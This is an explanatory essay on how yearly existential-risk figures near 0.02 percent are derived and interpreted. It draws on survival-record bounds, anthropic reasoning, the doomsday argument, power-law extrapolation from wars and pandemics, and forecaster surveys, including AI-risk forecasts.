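# Existential-risk estimates of about 0.02 percent a year: how they are derived and what they can support

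## What a risk of 0.02 percent a year means

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills every human or permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects. Since at least the 1990s, philosophers, economists and forecasters have tried to estimate the probability of such an event, whether from an asteroid, a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or artificial intelligence. Several of their methods give estimates near 0.02 percent a year, or 1 in 5,000.

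No standard source gives exactly 0.02 percent a year for all causes together. The closest published figure covers only one of many causes. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023), a study of whether faster science does more good than harm, uses specialists' forecasts to derive a yearly chance of 0.02286 percent (1 in 4,375) that an engineered pandemic ends civilisation, once the technology for making such pandemics has spread. The same derivation gives 0.00016 percent (1 in 625,000) with forecasts from superforecasters, people with a tested record of accuracy on short-run questions. Michael Aird, who compiled a database of existential-risk estimates in 2020, lists figures for the total risk that run from about 0.01 to 0.7 percent once he converts them to yearly rates, none of them 0.02. The 0.02 percent figure is therefore an order-of-magnitude claim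 that the yearly risk is nearer to 1 in 5,000 than to 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe

Extinction means that no humans are left. Existential catastrophe includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent tyranny, so it is at least as likely as extinction. Forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as one that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years, which today means over 820 million deaths. Survivors of most such events could rebuild, so a global catastrophe is far more likely than extinction.

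The meaning of 0.02 percent a year depends on which event it describes. For extinction, it is a 1 in 5,000 chance that everybody dies this year. For existential catastrophe, it may include futures in which billions of people survive in a ruined or captive world, in which case the risk of extinction is lower. For global catastrophe, it would be low by historical standards. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2 percent a year, and puts the rate at 0.2 percent a year for events that killed 10 percent. Anyone who gave 0.02 percent for an event that kills 10 percent would be claiming that such events are now a tenth as likely as their historical rate.

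Published work often shifts between these meanings. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a book chapter on existential hazards, notes that some of the studies it reviews concern extinction, others concern civilisational collapse or global catastrophe, and some don't specify a severity. One paper in Aird's database puts "global catastrophic risk" at 0.2 percent a year, and he points out that an earlier review seems to have taken this for a risk of extinction. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could cause death on a global scale, but its model uses the term for the yearly probability of human extinction.

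A newer example is a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts saw a one-in-five chance that within five years AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions. Spread evenly, that is about 4.5 percent a year, more than 200 times 0.02 percent. The two figures can both be right because the surveyed event can fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Eight million deaths are a tenth of one percent of humanity, and AI could gain dangerous weapons capabilities without killing anyone.

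Looser wording is a bigger problem, because nobody can assess an estimate without knowing which outcomes it includes. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could possibly count as similarly bad. The question is fair, since the outcomes covered by the words in brackets may account for most of the probability.

### From one year to a century

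The yearly risk, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The cumulative risk is the chance that it happens at some time within a longer period. To get through *t* years humanity has to get through each of them in turn, so with a constant yearly risk *r* the chance of survival is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *t* times. For small *r* that product is almost exactly exp(−*rt*), where exp is the exponential function. Hence:

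cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−*rt*)

For a risk of 0.02 percent a year, *r* is 0.0002. Over a century, *rt* is 0.02 and the formula gives 1.98 percent. Multiplying the annual risk by 100 gives 2 percent, which is slightly too high because it also counts risk in the years after a catastrophe has already happened. The error is negligible over a century but large over 5,000 years, where multiplication gives 100 percent and the formula gives 63 percent.

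Two better-known figures are useful for comparison. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Solving the formula for the yearly rate gives *r* = −ln(1 − *P*)/*t*, where *P* is the cumulative risk over *t* years, so Ord's figure is equivalent to about 0.18 percent a year. (Aird's database has 0.19 because he first rounds 1 in 6 up to 17 percent.) The table extends all three figures at a constant yearly rate. The results are only arithmetic, and Ord made no claim about the next thousand years.

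| Yearly risk | Ten years | A century | A thousand years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 percent | 0.2 percent | 1.98 percent | 18 percent | 5,000 years |
| 0.1 percent (Stern Review) | 1.0 percent | 9.5 percent | 63 percent | 1,000 years |
| 0.18 percent (Ord) | 1.8 percent | 16.7 percent | 84 percent | about 550 years |

The average wait is 1/*r*, or 5,000 years at 0.02 percent a year, and it is easy to misread as a date. At that rate, the catastrophe has an even chance of happening within about 3,470 years. If the rate stays constant, the average remaining wait does not shrink as time passes, so a civilisation that has already lasted 4,000 years still has 5,000 ahead of it on average.

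The Stern Review's 0.1 percent a year is an assumption made to set a discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of a benefit because it lies in the future. The review finds no ethical reason to care less about people merely because they will live later, but it includes the 0.1 percent to allow for the possibility that they might not exist. Aird leaves the number out of his database because it was "not actually meant as an estimate". BioEdge's *The end is nigh!*, reporting on a 2016 document from two Oxford institutes, is less careful and presents the same 0.1 percent as something that scientists have suggested.

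Assuming an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year does little harm over a few decades of climate policy, but it matters much more over thousands of years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on whether extinction risk justifies discounting the far future, shows that at this rate humanity has a 99.3 percent chance of going extinct within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. At 0.02 percent a year, a fifth of that risk, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 13.5 percent, about 3,000 times as high.

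Ord meant his 1 in 6 as a rough estimate. He warned against treating his numbers as precise or completely objective, and said their purpose was to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* still asks whether they imply more precision than is warranted. Even as a rough estimate, his figure disagrees with 0.02 percent a year, because it is equivalent to 0.18 percent, nine times as much. Most other statements by prominent authors also imply rates above 0.02 percent. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* converts a set of them into yearly rates of roughly 0.07 to 1.5 percent. The converted rates depend partly on how many years are counted. For example, the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving this century, which becomes about 0.8 percent a year in that paper and 0.71 percent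 in Aird's database.

### When the risk changes from year to year

The constant rate is a simplifying assumption. If the yearly risk varies, the sum of the yearly risks replaces *rt* in the formula, and very different histories can have the same sum. A century with a cumulative risk of 2 percent could consist of a hundred years at 0.02 percent each, or of five dangerous years at about 0.4 percent each and ninety-five with no risk. Both average 0.02 percent a year, but in the second century that figure is twenty times too low for the five dangerous years and too high for the rest.

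Whether a yearly rate describes a risk well depends on the hazard. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) separates risks that can sensibly be stated per year, such as an asteroid impact, from risks tied to a one-time event, such as an invention. Asteroids arrive at much the same rate in any century. If the danger lies in the first few years after somebody builds a particular machine, a yearly average over a century depends mostly on the author's choice to average over that period.

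The forecasts that Clancy used show the effect. Specialists gave a 1.22 percent chance that by 2030 an engineered pathogen will have killed more than 1 percent of humanity within five years, 8 percent by 2050 and 10.25 percent by 2100. From these cumulative figures, Clancy calculated a yearly risk of 0.18 percent up to 2030, 0.35 percent from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05 percent afterwards. A constant rate fitted to the whole period would be about 0.14 percent, which is less than half the yearly risk from 2030 to 2050 and nearly three times the risk after 2050. Clancy treats the rise and fall as weak evidence because the panel had only 14 biosecurity specialists and their disagreements were larger than most of the changes.

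In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. At a constant rate, that is at least 1.05 percent a year, about fifty times 0.02 percent. But Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he called this his personal view and said the risk from today's models remains low, so he cannot have meant a constant rate, and most of his 10 percent must fall in the later years. The yearly figure also depends on the length of the window. A summary at the head of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortens "within the next decade" to "this decade". If this decade ends with 2030, the same 10 percent covers little more than four years, which is about 2.5 percent a year.

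Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. An average yearly figure can give a fairly good estimate of the risk over the next century but leave the chance of surviving much longer very uncertain. Suppose someone thinks the true yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.04 percent or zero. Their average is 0.02 percent, and their estimate of the risk over the coming century is 1.96 percent, almost the same as if they were certain the yearly risk was 0.02 percent. However, their estimate of the chance that humanity survives 10,000 years is 51 percent instead of 13.5 percent.

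### Expected deaths

With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.02 percent yearly chance of extinction corresponds to about 1.6 million expected deaths a year, or 4,500 a day. If the 0.02 percent refers to existential catastrophe in the wider sense, the number is lower, because part of the risk lies in outcomes that people survive. For one person, a 0.02 percent yearly chance of extinction is an added 0.02 percent chance of dying each year, which comes to 1.6 percent over eighty years.

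The average of 1.6 million deaths a year does not describe any actual year, because the catastrophe has a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody. If a disease killed 1.6 million people every year, doctors could use death certificates to see whether a treatment was working and try another if it wasn't, but extinction allows no second attempt. The average also leaves out everyone not yet born. Benthall, who multiplies hazard by exposure and vulnerability, points out that the exposure here is notionally all human life until the sun burns out.

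Many people also think that the loss of everyone is worse than the same number of deaths scattered over time. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent starts from British rules for nuclear waste sites, which treat a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people as unacceptable. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from a risk to the whole human population gives a limit of roughly 10<sup>−15</sup> a year. Kent argues that the acceptable risk of killing everyone must be far lower than that. A yearly risk of 0.02 percent is 200 billion times as high as 10<sup>−15</sup>. Nobody could show that a real activity meets such a limit, so the comparison is more useful as a warning about relying on averages than as a rule.

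### Frequency and degree of belief

Only one of the two common meanings of "probability" fits extinction risk. The other is frequency, as when a die shows a six in about a sixth of many throws. Frequency can also be used to check forecasts, since a forecaster who announces a 1 in 6 chance of rain is doing well if it rains on about a sixth of such days. But human extinction has never happened, and after the first case nobody would be left to count a second. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* observes that a frequency calculation therefore gives zero, which is not evidence of safety.

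In the second meaning, a probability is a degree of belief, or how confident a person is in a claim given the evidence. Someone who believes the yearly risk is 0.02 percent considers the catastrophe about as likely in a given year as drawing the one marked ball from an urn of 5,000. In *Existential Risks*, a founding paper of the field, Bostrom states that he uses "probability" to mean the best current subjective estimate. Frequencies still inform such estimates, since astronomers can count craters and historians can count epidemics, but someone has to judge how far those counts apply to an unprecedented event.

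Such beliefs have to obey the rules of probability, so no one can give a decade a higher risk than the century that contains it. They should also change with the evidence, but they can still differ widely. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. A risk of 0.02 percent a year is about 1 in 1,000 over five years.

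Surviving another year provides little evidence about which estimate of the yearly risk is right. Suppose one person puts the risk at 0.02 percent a year and another puts it at 1 percent. Both expect to be alive a year from now, and surviving that year would shift the odds between their views by only about 1 percent. A full century of survival would favour the lower figure by less than 3 to 1.

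## Estimates from history: survival so far and smaller disasters

A century of survival is weak evidence about a small yearly risk, but humans have survived for at least 2,000 centuries. That longer record gives an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. Another historical method extrapolates from past disasters, such as wars and epidemics, to one large enough to kill everyone.

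### Two hundred thousand years of survival

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) begin with fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia that are about 195,000 years old. They take 200,000 years as the age of the species and assume that the total yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and diseases, was constant at *r*. The chance of surviving the whole period is exp(−200,000*r*), which falls steeply as *r* rises.

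| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 82 percent |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10 percent |
| 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 5,000 (0.02 percent) | about 4 in a billion billion |

The paper expresses "modest confidence" that the annual natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 87,000, because any higher risk would have given humanity less than a 10 percent chance of lasting this long. It expresses "near certainty" that the risk is below 1 in 14,000. A longer record gives tighter bounds. If the species dates back 315,000 years, the age of some fossils from Morocco, the two figures become 1 in 137,000 and 1 in 23,000. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers the 10 percent bound to 1 in 870,000.

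These percentages give the chance of surviving this long if the risk had a certain value. Most readers want to know how likely the risk is to have that value, which also depends on how likely they thought it was before looking at the record. At the stricter bound, that earlier opinion hardly matters. Someone who initially thought a natural risk of 1 in 14,000 was a thousand times more likely than a negligible one would, after taking the record into account, think it a thousand times less likely.

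At a risk of 0.02 percent a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is exp(−40), which is too small for any reasonable prior belief to make 0.02 percent a plausible estimate of natural risk. An estimate of 0.02 percent for the yearly risk of extinction must therefore consist almost entirely of dangers that people have created or made worse. If natural causes contribute less than 1 in 87,000 a year, they account for less than 6 percent of a total risk of 1 in 5,000. Under the looser bound of 1 in 14,000, they account for at most 36 percent.

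The calculation assumes a constant risk, but if the risk varied over time, it still bounds the average. A more important question is whether natural hazards are as dangerous now as they were for early humans. They are probably less dangerous in some ways, because there are now more people living in more places. But modern travel can spread a disease that would once have died out locally, and a government could mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The bound still helps to judge claims that modern conditions have raised the risk. For natural disease to pose a 0.02 percent yearly risk of extinction, modern conditions must have made it at least 2.8 times as dangerous as the 1 in 14,000 bound allows, and at least 17 times as dangerous as the 1 in 87,000 bound allows.

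Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that the long record offers no such guarantee for nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and other inventions. They suspect that the risk from these is much higher, and give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was between 0.033 and 0.05 percent. The one in a thousand is only a supposition, but even a chance that small would make the risk from nuclear war that year higher than the risk from all natural causes combined.

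### Eighty years of nuclear weapons

For a human-made danger, the relevant record begins when people first created it. If a catastrophe has not happened in *n* years, a common statistical standard sets the upper bound on the yearly risk, *r*, at the value that would have given *n* years without a catastrophe only a 5 percent chance. Setting exp(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = 3.0, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

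Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years without a war that ended humanity, which puts the upper bound on the annual risk of such a war at 3/80, or a little under 4 percent. That is nearly 190 times 0.02 percent. Lowering the bound to 0.02 percent would take 15,000 years without such a war. The centuries before 1945 don't count toward that total, because nobody could have started a nuclear war then.

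The annual risk could be far below the upper bound of 4 percent. We would also expect eighty years without a catastrophe if the risk were zero, and those years favour 0.02 percent over 1 percent even more weakly than a full century would. Near misses provide further evidence, but survival alone cannot show whether the risk from nuclear weapons is above or below 0.02 percent.

The calculation is almost useless for newer inventions. A technology that has existed for four years without causing a catastrophe could, by the same 5 percent standard, still pose a risk of 53 percent a year. (The shortcut 3/*n* would give 75 percent, because it is accurate only for longer records.) There are good reasons to reject a risk that high, but they have to come from evidence other than the four-year record.

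### The objection that observers only ever see survival

A well-known objection to using survival as evidence is that anyone who examines the record is bound to find that humans survived, because nobody would be here to examine it if humanity had gone extinct. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this distortion, called an observation selection effect, makes history a misleading guide to the deadliest events.

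Their example is a supervolcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago. They suppose that such an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years and that humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption and the inhabitants would survive on 50 of those, leaving observers on 550 planets. Only 50 of the 550, or 9 percent, would have an eruption in their past. Observers who took 9 percent as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows with the deadliness of the event, and for an event that would certainly kill everyone they recommend "no confidence" in estimates from history.

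If that is right, it also undermines an argument about particle accelerators. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees reasoned that accelerators would not trigger a collapse of the vacuum, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon with greater energy for 4.5 billion years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues reply that no one could have observed anything else. In a 2005 paper, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom try to avoid this difficulty by using the ages of planets. If something often destroyed planets, most observers would live on ones that formed early, but Earth formed comparatively late. This reasoning puts the rate of such cosmic disasters below one in a billion a year.

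Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bounds against this objection. They modelled the time a species needs to develop language, writing or science, after which it can study its own past. Suppose that this development normally takes a million years, but that species normally go extinct within a thousand. The few that succeed will have developed unusually quickly, and their histories will be about a thousand years long. Humanity's history of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against a high risk. If the development is a single step that could happen at any time, the bounds loosen only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, even when that step normally takes extremely long.

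The bounds fail only if the development could hardly have happened sooner than it did. If it had to take 190,000 years, only the last 10,000 years of survival would count as evidence. Humanity would have had a 13.5 percent chance of surviving those years at a risk of 0.02 percent a year, so natural risk could be that high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible that the timing was so fixed. They point out that some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Since the timing differed by more than 100,000 years between regions, the development could probably have happened faster everywhere.

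Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks that no correction is needed. He accepts that, among survivors, the historical frequency of deadly events is lower than the true rate. But life's long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel out.

On the imaginary planets, one hypothesis gives eruptions a 50 percent chance and a rival gives them a 5 percent chance. Under the rival, eruptions happen on 50 of the 1,000 planets, the inhabitants survive on 5 of those, and 955 planets have observers in all. If an observer finds an old eruption and considers only planets with observers, she compares 50 out of 550 with 5 out of 955, which favours the 50 percent hypothesis by about 17 to 1. But she was also less likely to be alive under that hypothesis, by 550 to 955. Taking both facts into account leaves 50 planets against 5, or 10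 to 1, which is the same ratio she would have found by ignoring selection effects and comparing 50 percent with 5 percent.

Thomas uses a fishing net to explain the mistake in the anthropic shadow argument. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so catching no small fish is weak evidence about whether the pond has any. The anthropic shadow seems to work in the same way. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish, even though Sarah could never have caught one. Similarly, learning that humanity has lasted for thousands of generations is evidence about the risk, whether or not anyone could have learnt the opposite.

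The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction. Her existence doesn't depend on whether Earth's inhabitants survived, so she can learn from the fact that they did, and Thomas argues that a human with the same geological record should reach the same conclusion. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, also argues against correcting for the effect, though its author says they are extremely uncertain. Thomas's reply seems right to the extent that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, but those who refuse to count their own existence as evidence will not accept it.

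The dispute matters less than it seems for a figure of 0.02 percent, because some evidence about natural extinction doesn't depend on human survival. A species facing a risk of 0.02 percent a year would last 5,000 years on average. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and that the median for human-like species is about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils. The highest extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 per million years. Human observers could have existed whatever happened to most of these species, and the species' record agrees with the human one. Large eruptions may be more frequent, perhaps one every 17,000 years, but people in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba eruption, so most such eruptions probably don't come close to killing everyone.

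### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument estimates a yearly risk without using any record of disasters. It starts from the number of people born so far, about 100 billion, and assumes that a person alive today is equally likely to have any place in the order of all human births, past and future. That person has only a 1 percent chance of being among the first 1 percent, so the total is unlikely to exceed 10 trillion.

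Simpson's *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) derives a formula from this idea. With 100 billion past births, the chance that humanity ends before another *B* births is *B*/(*B* + 100 billion). At 140 million births a year, this gives 0.14 percent for the coming year and an even chance of lasting about another 700 years. Simpson then allows for the number of past births to be wrong by a factor of three and gets a 13 percent chance that humanity does not survive the century, which he approximates as 0.2 percent a year. One of his charts includes a line for 0.02 percent a year, but only for comparison. The formula would give that figure only if births fell to about 20 million a year.

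The main objection is that a person is more likely to exist in a universe that contains more people. If humanity's total population is ten times larger, a given person is ten times less likely to have any particular place in the birth order, but there are also ten times as many chances for that person to exist. The two effects cancel, which removes the argument for an early end. Simpson replies that a universe can contain many people because it has a few long-lived civilisations or because it has a great many short-lived ones. A person whose place in the birth order is around 100 billion is more likely to live in the second kind of universe, so favouring populous universes gives no reason to expect a long future for humanity.

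This reply depends on contested assumptions about how to count possible observers, and different versions of the argument give very different results. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* rates the method very low for rigour. One version it lists gives a less than 2.5 percent chance of extinction over the next 5,100 years, and another gives 20 percent over a century. At a constant rate, the first is at most 0.0005 percent a year and the second is about 0.22 percent, more than 400 times as much. The argument also ignores what the dangers are, so it would give the same yearly risk if nobody had ever invented nuclear weapons, as long as the number of births had been the same. At best it suggests a starting estimate, which should then be revised using evidence about actual hazards.

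### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Extinction has never happened, but there have been many smaller disasters, and they are more common the smaller they are. For wars and some other hazards the decline is fairly regular: each tenfold increase in deaths divides the frequency by about the same factor. A pattern of this kind is called a power law. If disasters of a given size happen at a yearly rate *R*, those at least *k* times as large happen at a rate of

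*R* × *k*<sup>−α</sup>

where α is the tail exponent. The larger it is, the faster the frequency falls.

Suppose, for illustration, that disasters killing at least 1 percent of humanity happen once a century, a rate of 1 percent a year. A disaster a hundred times as large would kill everyone.

| Tail exponent | Frequency falls by a factor of | Yearly rate of disasters that kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
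| 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 percent |
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 percent |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 0.001 percent |

An exponent of 0.85 would give 0.02 percent, and real historical rates can give it too. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the rate falls from 2 to 0.2 percent a year as the death toll rises from 1 to 10 percent of humanity, which is an exponent of 1. Extending that trend through another tenfold rise in the death toll gives 0.02 percent a year for events that kill everyone.

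The last step extends the pattern far beyond the data, so the result does not confirm the figure. A rate of 0.2 percent a year amounts to one event in five centuries, so the exponent depends heavily on a single observation. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 1, the same starting rate of 2 percent would give 0.002 percent. The pattern also may not hold all the way to extinction. A war becomes harder to fight as the combatants die, and an epidemic has to reach people on remote islands before it can kill everyone. But a new weapon could make enormous disasters more likely than past disasters suggest.

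The choice of curve can matter even for hazards unrelated to human behaviour. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* describes two attempts to estimate how often a severe solar storm strikes the Earth. A researcher behind one of them compared the two and concluded that the probability lies "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

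### Six centuries of war

In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo (2024) shows how much depends on the curve when the hazard is war. He used estimates of the share of humanity that died in conflicts in each year from 1400 to 2000. The early records are badly incomplete, so he adjusted them with the help of Peter Brecke, who collected the data. Brecke guessed that the records include only 3 to 5 percent of the deaths in 1400, and called his guesses "not much better than a wild-assed guess". The adjustment moves the deadliest years from the two world wars to the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War.

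Even after the adjustment, conflict never killed more than 1 percent of humanity in one year. To estimate the chance of extinction, Grilo had to extend a curve from there to 100 percent. He fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of the years. He then fitted one type, the Pareto distribution (which follows a power law), to larger and smaller groups of deadly years.

| Curve and data | Yearly chance that conflict kills everyone |
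|---|---|
| Median of all the curves, deadliest tenth of years | 0 |
| Pareto, deadliest tenth of years | too small for the computer to register |
| Generalised Pareto, deadliest tenth of years | 0.035 percent |
| 95th percentile of all the curves, deadliest tenth of years | about 5 percent |
| Pareto, deadliest 48 percent of years | about 0.012 percent |
| Pareto, deadliest 32 years | 9 in a trillion |

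The 5 percent result is plainly wrong, because at that rate humanity would have had less than one chance in a trillion of surviving from 1400 to 2000. The 0.035 percent result is harder to dismiss, and it is close to 0.02 percent. The generalised Pareto is a more flexible version of the Pareto, and there are theoretical reasons to use it for extremes. It also fit slightly better numerically than the ordinary Pareto, although Grilo says that its fit looks much worse on a graph.

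Grilo prefers the result from the 32 deadliest years, because the worst years are the most relevant to extinction, and concludes that the risk is "astronomically low". Death tolls above about 0.1 percent of humanity become rare much faster than a curve fitted to milder years would predict, which is a good reason not to rely on the milder years. However, the worst years cluster in the seventeenth century, so the result may reflect only a few wars, in a period for which the death tolls are mostly guesswork.

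Grilo's estimate depends heavily on which years he includes. When he uses nearly half of all the years instead of his preferred 32, the annual figure is about 14 million times higher and roughly matches an estimate by Stephen Clare. Clare fitted a Pareto distribution to another set of war data and estimated a 0.95 percent chance that war causes extinction between 2023 and 2099, which Grilo converts to 0.0124 percent a year.

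Nuclear weapons existed in only the last 55 of the 601 years. Grilo answers that weapons also improved during the earlier centuries, and that the data still suggest a negligible risk. This answer is less convincing because no weapon before 1945 could have killed hundreds of millions of people in a day. A pattern in past wars is evidence about future ones only if the means of fighting stay similar enough, and one cannot tell from the data whether they have.

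### Biological weapons and a figure of 0.02 percent

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, applied a power law to biological weapons. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, they took an exponent of 0.5 from earlier research, which means that attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. They extended this pattern from one death to 5 billion, which gives each attack about a 1 in 70,000 chance of killing more than 5 billion people. They assumed that there would be one attack a year and that one in ten such disasters would end in extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk of 0.00014 percent.

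For war they used an exponent of 0.41, a new war every two years, and a 10 percent chance that biological weapons would be responsible if a war killed more than 5 billion people. With the same one in ten chance of extinction, the result is 0.00005 percent a year. Over a range from one death to 5 billion, the small difference between exponents of 0.5 and 0.41 changes the estimated frequency of the largest disasters by a factor of more than seven.

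Another of their models uses a risk assessment of laboratory research on dangerous pathogens. They start from a yearly chance of 0.002 to 0.1 percent that a laboratory accident in the United States causes a global pandemic. They double it to include deliberate misuse and multiply it by four to include other countries. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary". This gives a risk of existential catastrophe between 0.0000016 and 0.00008 percent a year.

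All these results are far below 0.02 percent, but the highest estimate in the same paper's table comparing the costs and benefits of prevention is 0.02 extinctions per century. Dividing by 100 gives 0.02 percent a year, though the paper does not state this as a yearly risk. The number comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. Spread over the 92 years from 2008 to 2100, 2 percent is 0.022 percent a year.

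The paper does contain an estimate of about 0.02 percent a year, but it covers only one danger and comes from a survey, not historical data. It is more than 140 times the highest of the estimates based on terrorism, war and laboratory accidents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie explain that those estimates are conservative because they leave out the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced biological weapons easier to build. Survey respondents could take that technology into account, but the authors warn that the answers were probably "highly subjective and unreliable".

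## Asking experts and forecasters

Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their highest figure from an informal survey at a conference in 2008. Researchers have since asked more people similar questions, given them more time to think, and paid them for good answers. Unlike a curve fitted to past disasters, a person can take account of technology too new to have a history. But the answers vary a great deal with the wording of the question and with who agrees to answer it.

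### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, the participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts. The institute gave prizes for good arguments.

An ordinary forecasting tournament rewards accurate forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls such tournaments "misaligned" with the study of existential risk, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly. If humanity went extinct, no one could be rewarded for predicting it. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions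 came closest got the highest scores. If the experts' median forecast was 3 percent, a participant who had predicted it would be 2.5 percent scored better than one who had predicted 10 percent, whatever either of them thought the true risk was.

People who are good at predicting others' forecasts also tend to be more accurate on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades. The method can also reward familiarity with a group. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, notes that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, though they were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

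The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes combined, and the median superforecaster 1 percent. Counted from the middle of 2022, these are equivalent to 0.079 and 0.013 percent a year, so 0.02 percent lies between them, closer to the superforecasters' figure. The institute counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. It left out permanent tyranny and most kinds of collapse, so forecasts of existential catastrophe would have been higher.

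The table gives the medians for AI alone. The last column is arithmetic and assumes a constant yearly risk.

| Event caused by AI, and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly risk to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01 percent | 0.73 percent | 2.13 percent | 0.027 percent |
| Global catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35 percent | 5 percent | 12 percent | 0.16 percent |
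| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001 percent | 0.03 percent | 0.38 percent | 0.005 percent |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02 percent | 1.1 percent | 3 percent | 0.039 percent |

The superforecasters' estimates work out to a yearly risk of about 0.02 percent for a global catastrophe and about 0.005 percent for extinction. The AI experts' estimates give about 0.04 percent a year for extinction alone.

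In the table, the AI experts' forecast of extinction by 2030 is also 0.02 percent, but this is the cumulative risk over eight and a half years, equivalent to 0.0024 percent a year. Quoting it as a yearly risk would exaggerate the forecast by a factor of 8.5.

A constant rate also hides how unevenly the participants spread the risk over time. The superforecasters put the cumulative risk of a global catastrophe at 0.01 percent by the end of 2030 and 0.73 percent by the end of 2050. That increase averages 0.036 percentage points a year, about thirty times the rate before 2031.

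| Implied yearly risk | To 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.0012 percent | 0.036 percent | 0.028 percent |
| Global catastrophe, AI experts | 0.041 percent | 0.24 percent | 0.15 percent |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.00001 percent | 0.0015 percent | 0.007 percent |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.0024 percent | 0.054 percent | 0.039 percent |

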